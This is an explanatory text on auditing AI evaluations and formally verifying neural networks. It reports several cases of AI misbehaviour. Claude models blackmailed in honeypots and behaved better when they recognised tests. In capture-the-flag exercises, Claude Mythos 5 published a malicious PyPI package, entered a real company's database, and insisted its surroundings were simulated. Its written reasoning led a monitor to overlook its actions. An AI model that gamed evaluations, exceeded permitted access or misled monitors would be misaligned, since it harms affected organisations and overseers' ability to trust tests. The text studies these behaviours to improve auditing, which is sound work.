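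Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial honeypots, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from the honeypots, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no honeypot training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

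Optimising a test score can improve the score far more than it improves the behaviour the score is supposed to represent. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 22% of dilemmas, whether or not they resemble the test, and a tenth of them do. If training lowers the rate to 1% on that tenth and changes nothing else, misbehaviour on the test falls by about 95%, but the overall rate falls only from 22% to 19.9%.

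Developers can also optimise a score without training on lookalikes, by trying several training datasets or saved versions of a model and keeping whichever scores best. Kutasov and colleagues compared many datasets by their honeypot rates, so the low rate for the advice data partly reflects selection. The audit result is better evidence if the audit played no part in that selection. Optimising scores is also becoming automated. Anthropic has had Claude train models on its own to improve their scores on public benchmarks of deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks.

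An auditor should ask which tests guided the training, the choice of data or the choice of the final version. Scores on those tests show that the optimisation worked, but evidence about deployment has to come from a test that guided none of these decisions. If scores rise a lot on the tests that guided development and little on the others, the improvement may not carry over to deployment. In their best result, Kutasov and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 never misbehaved on the honeypots, but they describe this as its performance on the current tests and do not guarantee the same behaviour in other situations.

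### Different settings and interfaces

A language model's behaviour depends on the instructions, filters and settings around it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models working as agents. The same agent often got different results when it repeated a task under identical conditions, and rewording a request without changing its meaning could make it fail. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly, so a higher-scoring model may not be more reliable. Evaluators can test for this by repeating a benchmark with reworded prompts and different settings. If the failure rate changes by more than sampling error, the rate measured in a single setting is a poor guide to deployment.

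The public usually reaches a model through an app or website, while testers often use the interface that the company sells to software developers, because it is easier to automate. In January 2024, about 50 experts tested five models on election questions through developer interfaces and rated half of the answers inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 gave the answer that Californians could vote by text message, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024). Meta objected that Llama 2 was meant for developers and that the public wouldn't use it to ask about elections. The testers pointed out that public chatbots such as Perplexity Labs and Poe ran on it. In the Las Vegas Sun version of their article, they also acknowledged that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as web chatbots. Their test was good evidence about Llama 2 but couldn't establish an error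 rate for any particular chatbot built on it.

The same question applies to a much larger test from October 2026. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of seven AI services' answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Gardner presents these as rates for the platforms voters use, but the announcement doesn't state which interface the testers used for each. Companies add election safeguards to their products. Anthropic, for example, directs people to accurate voting information. If such a safeguard operates only in the app, a test through the developer interface will overstate the errors app users see.

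An evaluator can settle such a dispute by asking the same questions through both interfaces on the same day and having people mark the answers without knowing which interface produced them. If the error rates were similar, the developer's objection would not hold. If they differed greatly, the result would apply only to the interface tested.

Scoring rules can also make studies appear to disagree. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), another study of election answers, found problems in 29% of responses to general questions in English, about twice Gardner's 13.9%. But 16 of those percentage points were incomplete or unclear answers. Wrong and outdated answers made up 12% of responses, close to Gardner's figure, although the two studies used different questions.

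### Different users and different requests

Users differ in language as well as in what they ask. In Gardner's test, 32% of Spanish questions about voting led to a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes a study of how chatbots' election answers vary between users, though its researchers thought it too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias. Breaking down results by language and type of user would reveal differences like these. Case A's claim covers only English, so a company that launches the assistant in Spain needs a new test.

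Even if a model handles each kind of request exactly as it did in the test, the overall failure rate depends on how common each kind is. Yu and colleagues propose weighting each benchmark result accordingly:

$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{real-world prevalence}$$

The earlier comparison of self-harm with hate and toxicity in Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, used this formula. The prevalences came from WildChat, a collection of conversations. Yu and colleagues also report results for two other categories, but those do not follow from the formula. The table gives both versions as expected failures per 100,000 queries.

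| Category | Failure rate on the benchmark | Share of real queries | Failures per 100,000, recomputed | Failures per 100,000, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 7 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 153 | 1,150 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 901 | 120 |

For violence, 0.194 × 0.0079 is about 0.0015, and for sexual content, 0.152 × 0.0593 is about 0.0090. The formula therefore gives about six times as many failures for sexual content as for violence, whereas the printed figures show violence as by far the largest source. A developer who set priorities only by the number of failures and relied on the printed column would work on the wrong problem first.

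The severity of failures matters as well as their number, but the formula gives equal weight to a harmful answer about suicide and an explicit story. The assumption that failure rates are the same on real and benchmark requests is also doubtful if, for instance, users' sexual requests are milder than those in the test. The prevalences come from WildChat conversations, and the people who had them may not resemble the users of another product.

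Yu and colleagues also use the method to make a rough estimate of what copyright failures would cost a platform. GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of a benchmark's copyright tests. They assume that a medium-sized platform handles 3.6 million queries a year and that 1% of these are relevant attempts to get round the model's refusals, which gives 216 failures. If 0.2% of those failures lead to legal action, at an average cost of $31,591, the expected cost is about $13,600 a year. The 1% is the share of all jailbreak-like queries, whatever their subject, so it is probably too high for copyright. However, the calculation makes this assumption explicit, which the benchmark score alone does not.

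Companies have much better data on prevalence than outsiders do. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of American conversations in the Claude app concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% contained requests that broke Anthropic's election rules. If only a tenth of the election conversations asked how to vote, and Claude got a third of those wrong, as in Gardner's test, there would be 17 wrong or outdated answers per 100,000 conversations, compared with 2 prohibited requests. A benchmark of only prohibited requests would miss most election-related failures, though a single successful disinformation campaign could do more damage than many outdated answers.

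### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 transcripts of real use. The models were scored by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best within each of the three commercial families.

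Li and colleagues chose the questions that worked best for each model, so these scores measure an ability they deliberately drew out. The scores don't measure how often a model considers, unprompted, whether a conversation is a test. The style of the transcripts also affected the results. Models tended to judge conversations written by Claude to be real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in their ratings of the real transcripts.

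How often models recognise a test without being asked varies greatly from test to test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of remarks about being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its own tests, but treats the count as a lower limit because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often remarked on being tested.

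Recognising a test matters only if it changes how a model behaves, and some evidence suggests that it does. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming* cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Sonnet 4.5's internal activations to suppress its remarks about being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave in honeypots, so it had previously behaved well in those tests partly because it recognised them as tests.

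If a model recognises that it is being tested, a clean result is weaker evidence, by an amount an auditor can estimate. Suppose case A's assistant recognised 80% of the 520 requests as tests and may have behaved better on those. Only the other 104 answers are direct evidence of how it treats requests it believes are real, and the 95% upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.57% to 2.8%. If the auditor knows about recognition only from the model's remarks, the true limit could be higher still. Li and colleagues point out that recognition can also make a model look worse than it is, because the model may misbehave in a simulation if it believes its actions there have no consequences.

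### Tools and permissions missing from the test

When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its training against harmful behaviour consisted of conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this was the main reason those models resorted to blackmail when they worked as agents. The training had been enough for chat but did not carry over to a model that could read a company's email and act on it. A chat benchmark would also have missed the problem, because it gives the model no tools. An auditor can look for this gap by listing every tool and permission the deployed system has and marking which ones the test included.

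In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. A further search found a fourth case, and in September Anthropic published an alignment assessment of all four. The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice target to find a hidden piece of information. Every prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

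In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic accepted such statements as the explanation for the attacks, but in September it concluded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote. Its researchers had replayed parts of the transcript, adding stronger signs that the targets were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged the possible harm more often, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

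Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that it had reached a real company, but assumed the company was taking part in the exercise. In replays, the model acted against the target 69% of the time. Adding proof that the company was real left the rate almost unchanged at 67%, while a notice forbidding access reduced it to 23%. A test that varied only how realistic the target looked would have missed the much larger effect of the notice.

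The incidents show that a model can do to real systems what it does in an exercise, so an evaluator shouldn't dismiss a harmful action merely because the model called its surroundings fake. They don't provide a failure rate for ordinary use, because the models had instructions to attack something and Anthropic had switched off the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, many from quite different tasks, and found no other case as severe. The danger didn't depend on a configuration error, however. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model also took unauthorised actions online.

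Anthropic then built simulated versions of the exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every harmful run, the model had expressed the correct belief that at least part of the situation was fake. These rates therefore don't show whether the models would do the same to a real company. The program running the simulation also tried to provoke misbehaviour, and nobody knows how often real users set impossible tasks of this kind.

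The large difference between Mythos 5 and the newer models is more informative than the rates themselves, but it doesn't hold in every scenario. Anthropic also gave other models each real transcript up to the point just before the harmful step. Opus 5 declined to take the next step every time in the Mythos 5 transcript, but it almost never declined in a transcript from an internal research model. Each replay covered only one turn and followed another model's earlier actions, so neither result predicts what Opus 5 would do if it started the exercise itself.

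### Blind data, held-out audits and monitoring

Evaluators can prevent contamination by keeping the test data secret. In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme, which runs models on data their developers can't see. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, participation is voluntary, and the first tests cover models that process images and text in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video analysis. NIST warns that results from so few tasks should not be taken to predict performance in all real applications, and that publishing them does not mean it approves a product.

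Keeping test items secret prevents a developer from training on them, but it can still train on similar items once it knows the subject and format. If it can submit many versions of a model and see each score, it can also select the version that happens to suit the hidden items. A model may still recognise that it is being tested, and a secret set of chat requests is no more informative than a public one about how the model uses tools.

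A held-out audit, which the developer doesn't use to guide training, can reveal training towards a test. For example, after the incidents, Anthropic built a new test of "biased reasoning", a model's habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and ran it on older and newer models. Average severity, on a scale from 1 to 10, was about 4 for Mythos 5 and below 2 for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had not been tracking this behaviour closely when it trained the newer models, so training towards the test is unlikely to explain their improvement.

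The simulated incidents lose that advantage as they are used. Anthropic has made them a standard part of testing before release, and future models may improve on them for the same reason that Sonnet 4.5 stopped blackmailing engineers. Audits can also be too imprecise to support a decision. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises in respecting boundaries. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version more useful. Anthropic released it and now considers the decision a mistake.

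Monitoring after release avoids most of these problems because it observes real users, real tools and the actual product. But it can detect a failure only after the failure has begun, and it can miss failures altogether. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a group that included the fourth case. Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the other cases. One monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the attack, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A company that cites months of use without an alert should therefore also report how many known incidents its monitor detects.

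## How a neural network is formally verified and how verifiers err

A formal proof also covers untested inputs, as long as the verifier is correct. Most verifiers rely on a few simple ideas, and a network with one input and two neurons is enough to illustrate them.

### A proof by hand

The network takes a number $x$ between −1 and 1 and computes

$$y = 1.5 - \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Each ReLU here is one neuron. The property to prove is that $y$ is above 0 for every permitted $x$.

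The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which pushes a range of possible values through the network one operation at a time. Since $x$ lies between −1 and 1, ReLU($x$) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU($-x$). Subtracting the largest possible value of each gives $y \ge 1.5 - 1 - 1 = -0.5$. This bound is true, but it doesn't prove that $y$ is positive, because it allows both neurons to output 1 at the same time, which would require $x$ to be both 1 and −1.

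Splitting the range at $x = 0$ removes the impossible combination. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs 0, so $y \ge 1.5 - 1 - 0 = 0.5$. If $x$ is between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0, and again $y \ge 0.5$. The two halves cover the whole range, which completes the proof.

### Linear relaxation and branch and bound

A verifier can often get a better bound before splitting anything if it keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. Linear relaxation does this by replacing the bent graph of ReLU with straight lines above and below it. For a neuron whose input $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, the lines are

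$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

where the verifier may choose any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. In the example, the upper lines are $(x+1)/2$ for the first neuron and $(1-x)/2$ for the second. They add up to 1 whatever $x$ is, so $y \ge 0.5$ without any splitting.

Straight lines are not always close enough. Over the same range of $x$, consider

$$y = 0.6 - \text{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$$

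The lowest value of $y$ is 0.1, at $x = 0.5$. At that point the upper line for the first neuron is at 0.75, although the neuron outputs only 0.5, so the relaxation can't rule out $y = -0.15$. Splitting at $x = 0$ helps here too. On the left half both neurons output 0 and $y$ is 0.6. On the right half the first neuron outputs exactly $x$, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ the second neuron outputs at least $(x-0.5)/2$. Together these give $y \ge 0.6 - x + (x - 0.5) = 0.1$. With $\alpha = 0$ the bound would be −0.4, and the verifier would have to split again.

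This alternation is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound, splits the problem in two if the bound is too weak, and repeats this on each part until every part has a positive bound. It can split the range of an input, as above, or split on whether a particular neuron is on or off. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observed in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools were converging on branch and bound with straight-line bounds, run on graphics processors. The winner that year, α,β-CROWN, automatically adjusts the slopes $\alpha$ to get the tightest bound it can. The β in its name refers to its method for taking earlier splits into account.

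### "Unknown" and "violated"

If the first network started from 0.9 instead of 1.5, the property would be false, because $y$ would be −0.1 at $x = 1$. Interval bound propagation would give a lower bound of −1.1. The bound is negative for both versions, although the property holds for one and fails for the other. A verifier that has only a negative bound must therefore answer "unknown". To answer "violated", it needs a specific input that violates the property, such as $x = 1$ in the 0.9 version.

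Verifiers usually look for such an input first, with the same attacks that researchers use to fool classifiers, because finding one makes the slower search for a proof unnecessary. Many tools print "sat" for "violated" and "unsat" for "proved". The competition's files describe the counterexample that a tool should look for, so "sat" (satisfiable) means that one exists, and "unsat", which can look like a failure, means that none does.

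A verifier's answer of "unknown" is not evidence that a network is unsafe. A program called ReluSplitter, which supplies one of the competition's benchmarks, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more neurons whose state, active or inactive, a verifier can't determine in advance. This makes a property harder to prove without changing whether it is true.

### Why verification is hard

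The general task is to prove that $h(x) > 0$ for all $x$ in a set $\mathcal{C}$. Each neuron that could be either on or off within that set can double the number of cases to check. A network with 300 such neurons could need $2^{300}$ cases, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Good bounds make it possible to handle most neurons without splitting them into cases, but no known method is fast on every network.

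The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, build test cases this way. They represent each true-or-false variable by an input $x$ between 0 and 1, and force it to be exactly 0 or 1 by requiring $x - \text{ReLU}(2x - 1) = 0$. More ReLUs check whether the variables satisfy each condition of the puzzle. Some input passes all the checks if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be a fast solver for every puzzle of this kind. Computer scientists call such problems NP-complete. (The requirement on $x$ is Manino and colleagues' own correction. An earlier published version of the construction also let through values between 0 and 1.)

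### Networks in the 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools from 11 teams. The main track had 3,373 properties of 467 networks, with a time limit for each property. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 properties (94%).

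One entrant, SuperSimple, was deliberately basic. It tries an attack, then straight-line bounds, and never splits the problem into smaller cases. It found 1,007 violations and 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 violations and 1,982 proofs. Simple methods are therefore often enough to show that a network is faulty, but most proofs needed more elaborate methods.

The table shows some of the networks and the best result on each. It leaves out one much higher result for the vision transformers, which the discussion of scoring below covers.

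| Network | Parameters | Properties solved |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| Vision transformers for small images | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45, all violations |
| Photograph classifier with 200 labels | 3.6 million | 178 of 200 |
| VGG16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

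The benchmark in the second row comes from Collins Aerospace, which still listed scalability as a problem in 2023. Seven tools have now solved every property in the benchmark.

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, because difficulty also depends on the property. A larger set of permitted inputs leaves more neurons unsettled. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but some of its 18 properties let only a single pixel change. Training also affects difficulty, and some developers train networks specifically to be easy to verify. Even so, in one benchmark that gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties of six such networks, it ran out of time on 5% of the properties overall and on 14% for the worst network.

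Frontier language models are far beyond this range, since even a small language model has more than ten times as many parameters as VGG16. Language models are also transformers, and the competition's transformers have only two or three layers. Their designers simplified them to make verification feasible, and the simplified models label about 60% of images correctly.

The sentence classifier is no exception, although its benchmark concerns chatbots that give medical advice or hide that they are machines. The verified network is a small filter that reads 30 numbers, which a separate language model has computed from the sentence. The proof does not cover the language model.

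### Hidden counterexamples

Verifiers are complicated programs with bugs. Anyone can check a "violated" answer by running the counterexample through the network. A "proved" answer is harder to check, because a counterexample may exist but be hard to find. In the VNN-COMP 2023 competition, a verifier called Marabou reported proofs for 100% of a vision-transformer benchmark, and no other participant could refute any of them. The result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an outside solver that Marabou used.

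Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to catch such errors by planting counterexamples hidden from the verifiers. For each one, they chose a random point close to the edge of the permitted set and trained the network to get that point slightly wrong, while also training it to withstand attacks everywhere else in the set. These aims conflict, and each round of training against new attacks tended to undo the previous one, so they trained on the attacks from the last 300 rounds together. They then attacked the finished networks much more heavily and kept only the counterexamples that the attacks failed to find, which were 206 of the 260 planted in 26 networks.

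A verifier that returns "proved" for any of these 206 cases is wrong. The counts below follow from the percentages that Zhou and colleagues published for each network.

| Verifier | False proofs | Hidden counterexamples in networks it could read |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | 206 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | 206 |
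| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 186 |

All the errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT involved average pooling, a layer that replaces each patch of an image with its mean. Both tools compute bounds with the same software library, auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the patches never overlap or leave gaps and gave wrong bounds without warning when they did. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Agreement between the two tools on such networks would have wrongly reassured an auditor, because both relied on the same faulty code. Marabou's false proofs concerned vision transformers and one network with a different kind of neuron. Its developers again suspect the connection to an outside solver, but the cause is still unknown.

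SoundnessBench also contains ordinary cases without planted counterexamples, and the faulty tools claimed the most proofs on these. On the vision transformers, the 2023 version of Marabou claimed to have proved every such case, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved none. On the networks with average pooling, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT claimed to have proved 70% to 75%, while PyRAT and Marabou claimed none. When a single tool, or a group of tools with shared code, claims proofs that no other tool can produce, an auditor should suspect a bug as well as a better method.

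PyRAT's clean record is weak evidence that it is reliable, because it gave no definite answer on any of the 186 cases and so could not have been wrong. The benchmark can also miss serious faults. Zhou and colleagues modified α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to discard a random share of the subproblems created at each split. On the four networks tested, the first false proof appeared only when the tools discarded between 38% and 45% of the subproblems.

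### Verifiers for program code

The tools in VNN-COMP analyse a network as a mathematical object. Other tools, called software verifiers, analyse the program that runs the network, including its rounding errors. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, which contains 912 short C programs. The programs range from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each comes with a property to check and the expected answer, and the property is false in about half of the cases.

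On average, the tools gave the correct answer in 11% of cases, an incorrect one in 3%, and an inconclusive one in the other 86%. About one in five definite answers was therefore wrong (3 out of 14). This matters more to an auditor than the 3% overall error rate, because an auditor acts only on definite answers. Results varied widely between tools. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer of a network at a time.

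For most of the programs, Manino and colleagues established the right answer independently, by trying every possible 32-bit input or by building the program so that the answer followed from its design. But for 125 of the 450 programs whose property should hold, they had to trust the answers of VNN-COMP's verifiers. If any of those proofs were false, the benchmark would mark a tool as wrong for finding a real violation.

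### What a competition score rewards

VNN-COMP gives a tool 10 points for a correct answer, whether "proved" or "violated", and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Answering "unknown" or running out of time scores zero. One error therefore cancels 15 correct answers, but a tool can still gain points on average by guessing if more than 15 in 16 of its guesses are right. At 95% accuracy, it would gain an average of two points per guess.

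SobolBox, one of the entrants, works roughly by sampling the network's outputs, searching for the most extreme ones, and answering "proved" if even those satisfy the property. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2026 SobolBox got full marks on two benchmarks, with 79 "proved" answers that were based on thorough testing rather than proof.

A tool also loses points for an error only if somebody discovers it. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they accept "proved" unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. In the 2026 result missing from the earlier table, a tool called ACT received credit for proving all 200 properties of the vision transformers, while the next best tool proved 123. The benchmark dates from 2023, the year of Marabou's false 100%, and its designers had removed the cases in which an attack could find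 a counterexample. They warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT may have a better method, and it checks its bounds against actual runs of the network. But nobody has confirmed its extra 77 proofs, and the competition could not have exposed them if they were false.

Penalties also affect the ranking less than the rule suggests, because a tool's score on a benchmark can't fall below zero. NeuralSAT had 86 incorrect results on the sentence classifiers, which brought its total on that benchmark to −3,270 points. This counted as 0, the same as if it had not entered the benchmark, and NeuralSAT still finished fourth overall.

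### Numerical tolerance

Computers round numbers, so the same counterexample can violate a constraint on one machine and just satisfy it on another. In earlier years the organisers therefore accepted counterexamples that missed a constraint by a tiny amount. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance changes the problem and could let two contradictory answers both count as correct.

For example, the output $y$ of the first network in this section never falls below 0.5 for permitted inputs, so a verifier that proves $y$ is always above 0.49999 is right. But if the organisers accept inputs up to 0.0001 outside the permitted range, another tool can submit $x = 1.0001$, for which $y$ is 0.4999, and receive credit for refuting the claim.

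Kaulen and colleagues published the 2025 results twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, SobolBox's incorrect results rose from 55 to 437, and its accepted "proved" answers fell by the same 382, from 1,122 to 740. All the additional errors were therefore "proved" answers that had counted as correct without the tolerance. The error count an auditor reads can depend more on the tolerance than on the verifier.

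Since 2026, the input of a counterexample has to lie exactly within the permitted set, and the organisers compute the output themselves with one fixed version of the software. If that output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample counts, and tools that answered "proved" lose points. If it breaks the property only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the organisers penalise neither the tool that found it nor the tools that answered "proved", so tools can still disagree about borderline cases. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because even the organisers' software rounds its results.

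### Incorrect results in 2025 and 2026

The table gives the number of incorrect results in the main track. A dash means that the tool did not take part.

| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance of one millionth | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
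| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| Vibecheck, Bright and n2v | – | – | 0 |

The benchmarks changed between the two years, so the columns don't show whether a tool improved. The counts also mix two kinds of error. The more serious is a false "proved", which gives false assurance about a network. The other is a "violated" answer without a valid counterexample, which wastes time, though the violation may be real. Agate's 955 errors are probably mostly of the less serious kind, since its developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples, and the organisers accepted none of them. For other tools, the published totals don't separate the two kinds, so an auditor would have to look at the individual results.

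α,β-CROWN's only error in 2026 came on a new set of planted counterexamples that its own team had proposed. That set contained 60 cases, and NeuralSAT had eight incorrect results on it. A benchmark with known answers can thus expose errors in a tool that has almost none elsewhere.

Vibecheck came a close second to α,β-CROWN, with no incorrect results. Two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent. It reported 1,161 violations, which the organisers could check by running the counterexamples. It also reported 1,947 proofs, and the evidence for most of these is that nobody has refuted them. The same is true of the proofs from older tools, but few people are likely to have read Vibecheck's code closely, so an independent check on its answers would be especially valuable.

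### Proof certificates

A proof certificate, like the one in case B's argument, makes such a check possible. Anyone relying on the result then has to trust only the program that checks the certificate, not the verifier. For a "violated" answer, the counterexample already makes this check possible.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) uses tree-shaped certificates. Each branching point records a split into cases, and each end point lists multipliers. The checker confirms that the splits cover every case. At each end point, it then multiplies the network's equations by the listed multipliers, adds them up, and confirms that the resulting equation cannot be satisfied.

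A certificate for the first network in this section would be a short proof by contradiction. It starts from the opposite of the property, that $y \le 0$ for some $x$, and splits on whether $x$ is positive. If $x$ is positive, the second neuron outputs 0 and the network's equation becomes $y + x = 1.5$. But $y \le 0$ and $x \le 1$, so $y + x \le 1$, a contradiction. The case where $x$ is not positive works the same way with $y - x = 1.5$. Finding the right split and multipliers can take a long search, but checking them takes only arithmetic.

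Real certificates are long because verifiers also record intermediate facts, or lemmas, such as "the second neuron outputs 0 when $x$ is positive". Each lemma needs its own proof, and many of the lemmas are useless. For networks based on ACAS Xu, an experimental system for avoiding collisions between aircraft, the average certificate had about 302,000 steps. On a set of image-classification properties, verification took 1,278 seconds on average and checking the certificates took 1,633. Of 180 properties of the ACAS Xu networks, 57 exhausted the 16 gigabytes of memory available.

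Isac and colleagues shorten certificates by working backwards from each contradiction and deleting the lemmas that weren't used to derive it. They also delete lemmas that were used but weren't needed. In the small example, the sum of 1 is 0.5 below the required 1.5. The contradiction would still hold if the upper limit on $x$ were 1.4, so a lemma that only lowered that limit from 1.4 to 1 could be deleted.

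Their best method reduced average certificate size by 37% to 82%, depending on the benchmark, and checking time by about 30% to 88%. Verification usually took 7% to 20% longer. Memory use fell as well. With the simplest version, which only deletes unused lemmas, none of the 180 ACAS Xu properties ran out of memory, and the verifier proved 107 of them instead of 82. Another 29 now reached the five-hour time limit.

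A checked certificate still leaves some things to trust. The checker may have bugs, though it is a much smaller program than the verifier. Somebody also has to translate the network and the property into equations, and the checker does not test whether that translation is correct. A certificate would have exposed the average-pooling bug only if the checker's equations for that layer had not contained the same mistake. A certificate also does not show that the installed program computes what the equations describe, or that the property matters for safety.

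So far, certificates are practical only for small networks. Isac and colleagues used every VNN-COMP benchmark that their certificate-producing version of Marabou could reasonably handle, and the largest of those networks had 1,750 neurons. The competition doesn't yet require certificates for proofs, although Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal.

Case B's network takes only six sensor readings, so it is probably small enough for a proof certificate. The manufacturer put the chance that the verifier's answer is wrong at only 1% because it had a certificate, and an auditor can test that figure by running the checker on the certificate. For a network too large for certificates, the auditor can ask for a second proof from a tool that shares no library with the first. The manufacturer could also use the training method behind SoundnessBench to plant counterexamples in networks with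 the same types of layer as its own, and check whether the verifier reports any of those networks as verified.

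## Checking that a proof covers the deployed program

Suppose the manufacturer in case B has run a separate checker on its proof certificate and found no error. The theorem then holds for the network's equations. But the aircraft runs a program that approximates those equations with limited-precision numbers, so its answers can differ from the exact ones.

### Rounding and the order of operations

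The main machine-learning libraries use single precision by default, which stores each number with 24 significant binary digits. From $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, up to twice that number, single precision can represent only even whole numbers. Consider the sum

$$2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$$

In exact arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 1. A computer working from left to right in single precision gets 0, because it can't store 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216 before subtracting. It gets 1 in double precision, which has 53 binary digits, or in single precision if it subtracts before adding the 1.

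A neural network mostly computes long sums, and the order of addition varies. Graphics processors split a sum into parts and add them in parallel, and the split can depend on the processor, the software library and the batch size (how many inputs the network handles at once). Manino and colleagues point out that ONNX, the file format for networks in VNN-COMP, doesn't specify the order. Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, and those that allow for rounding usually assume a single order.

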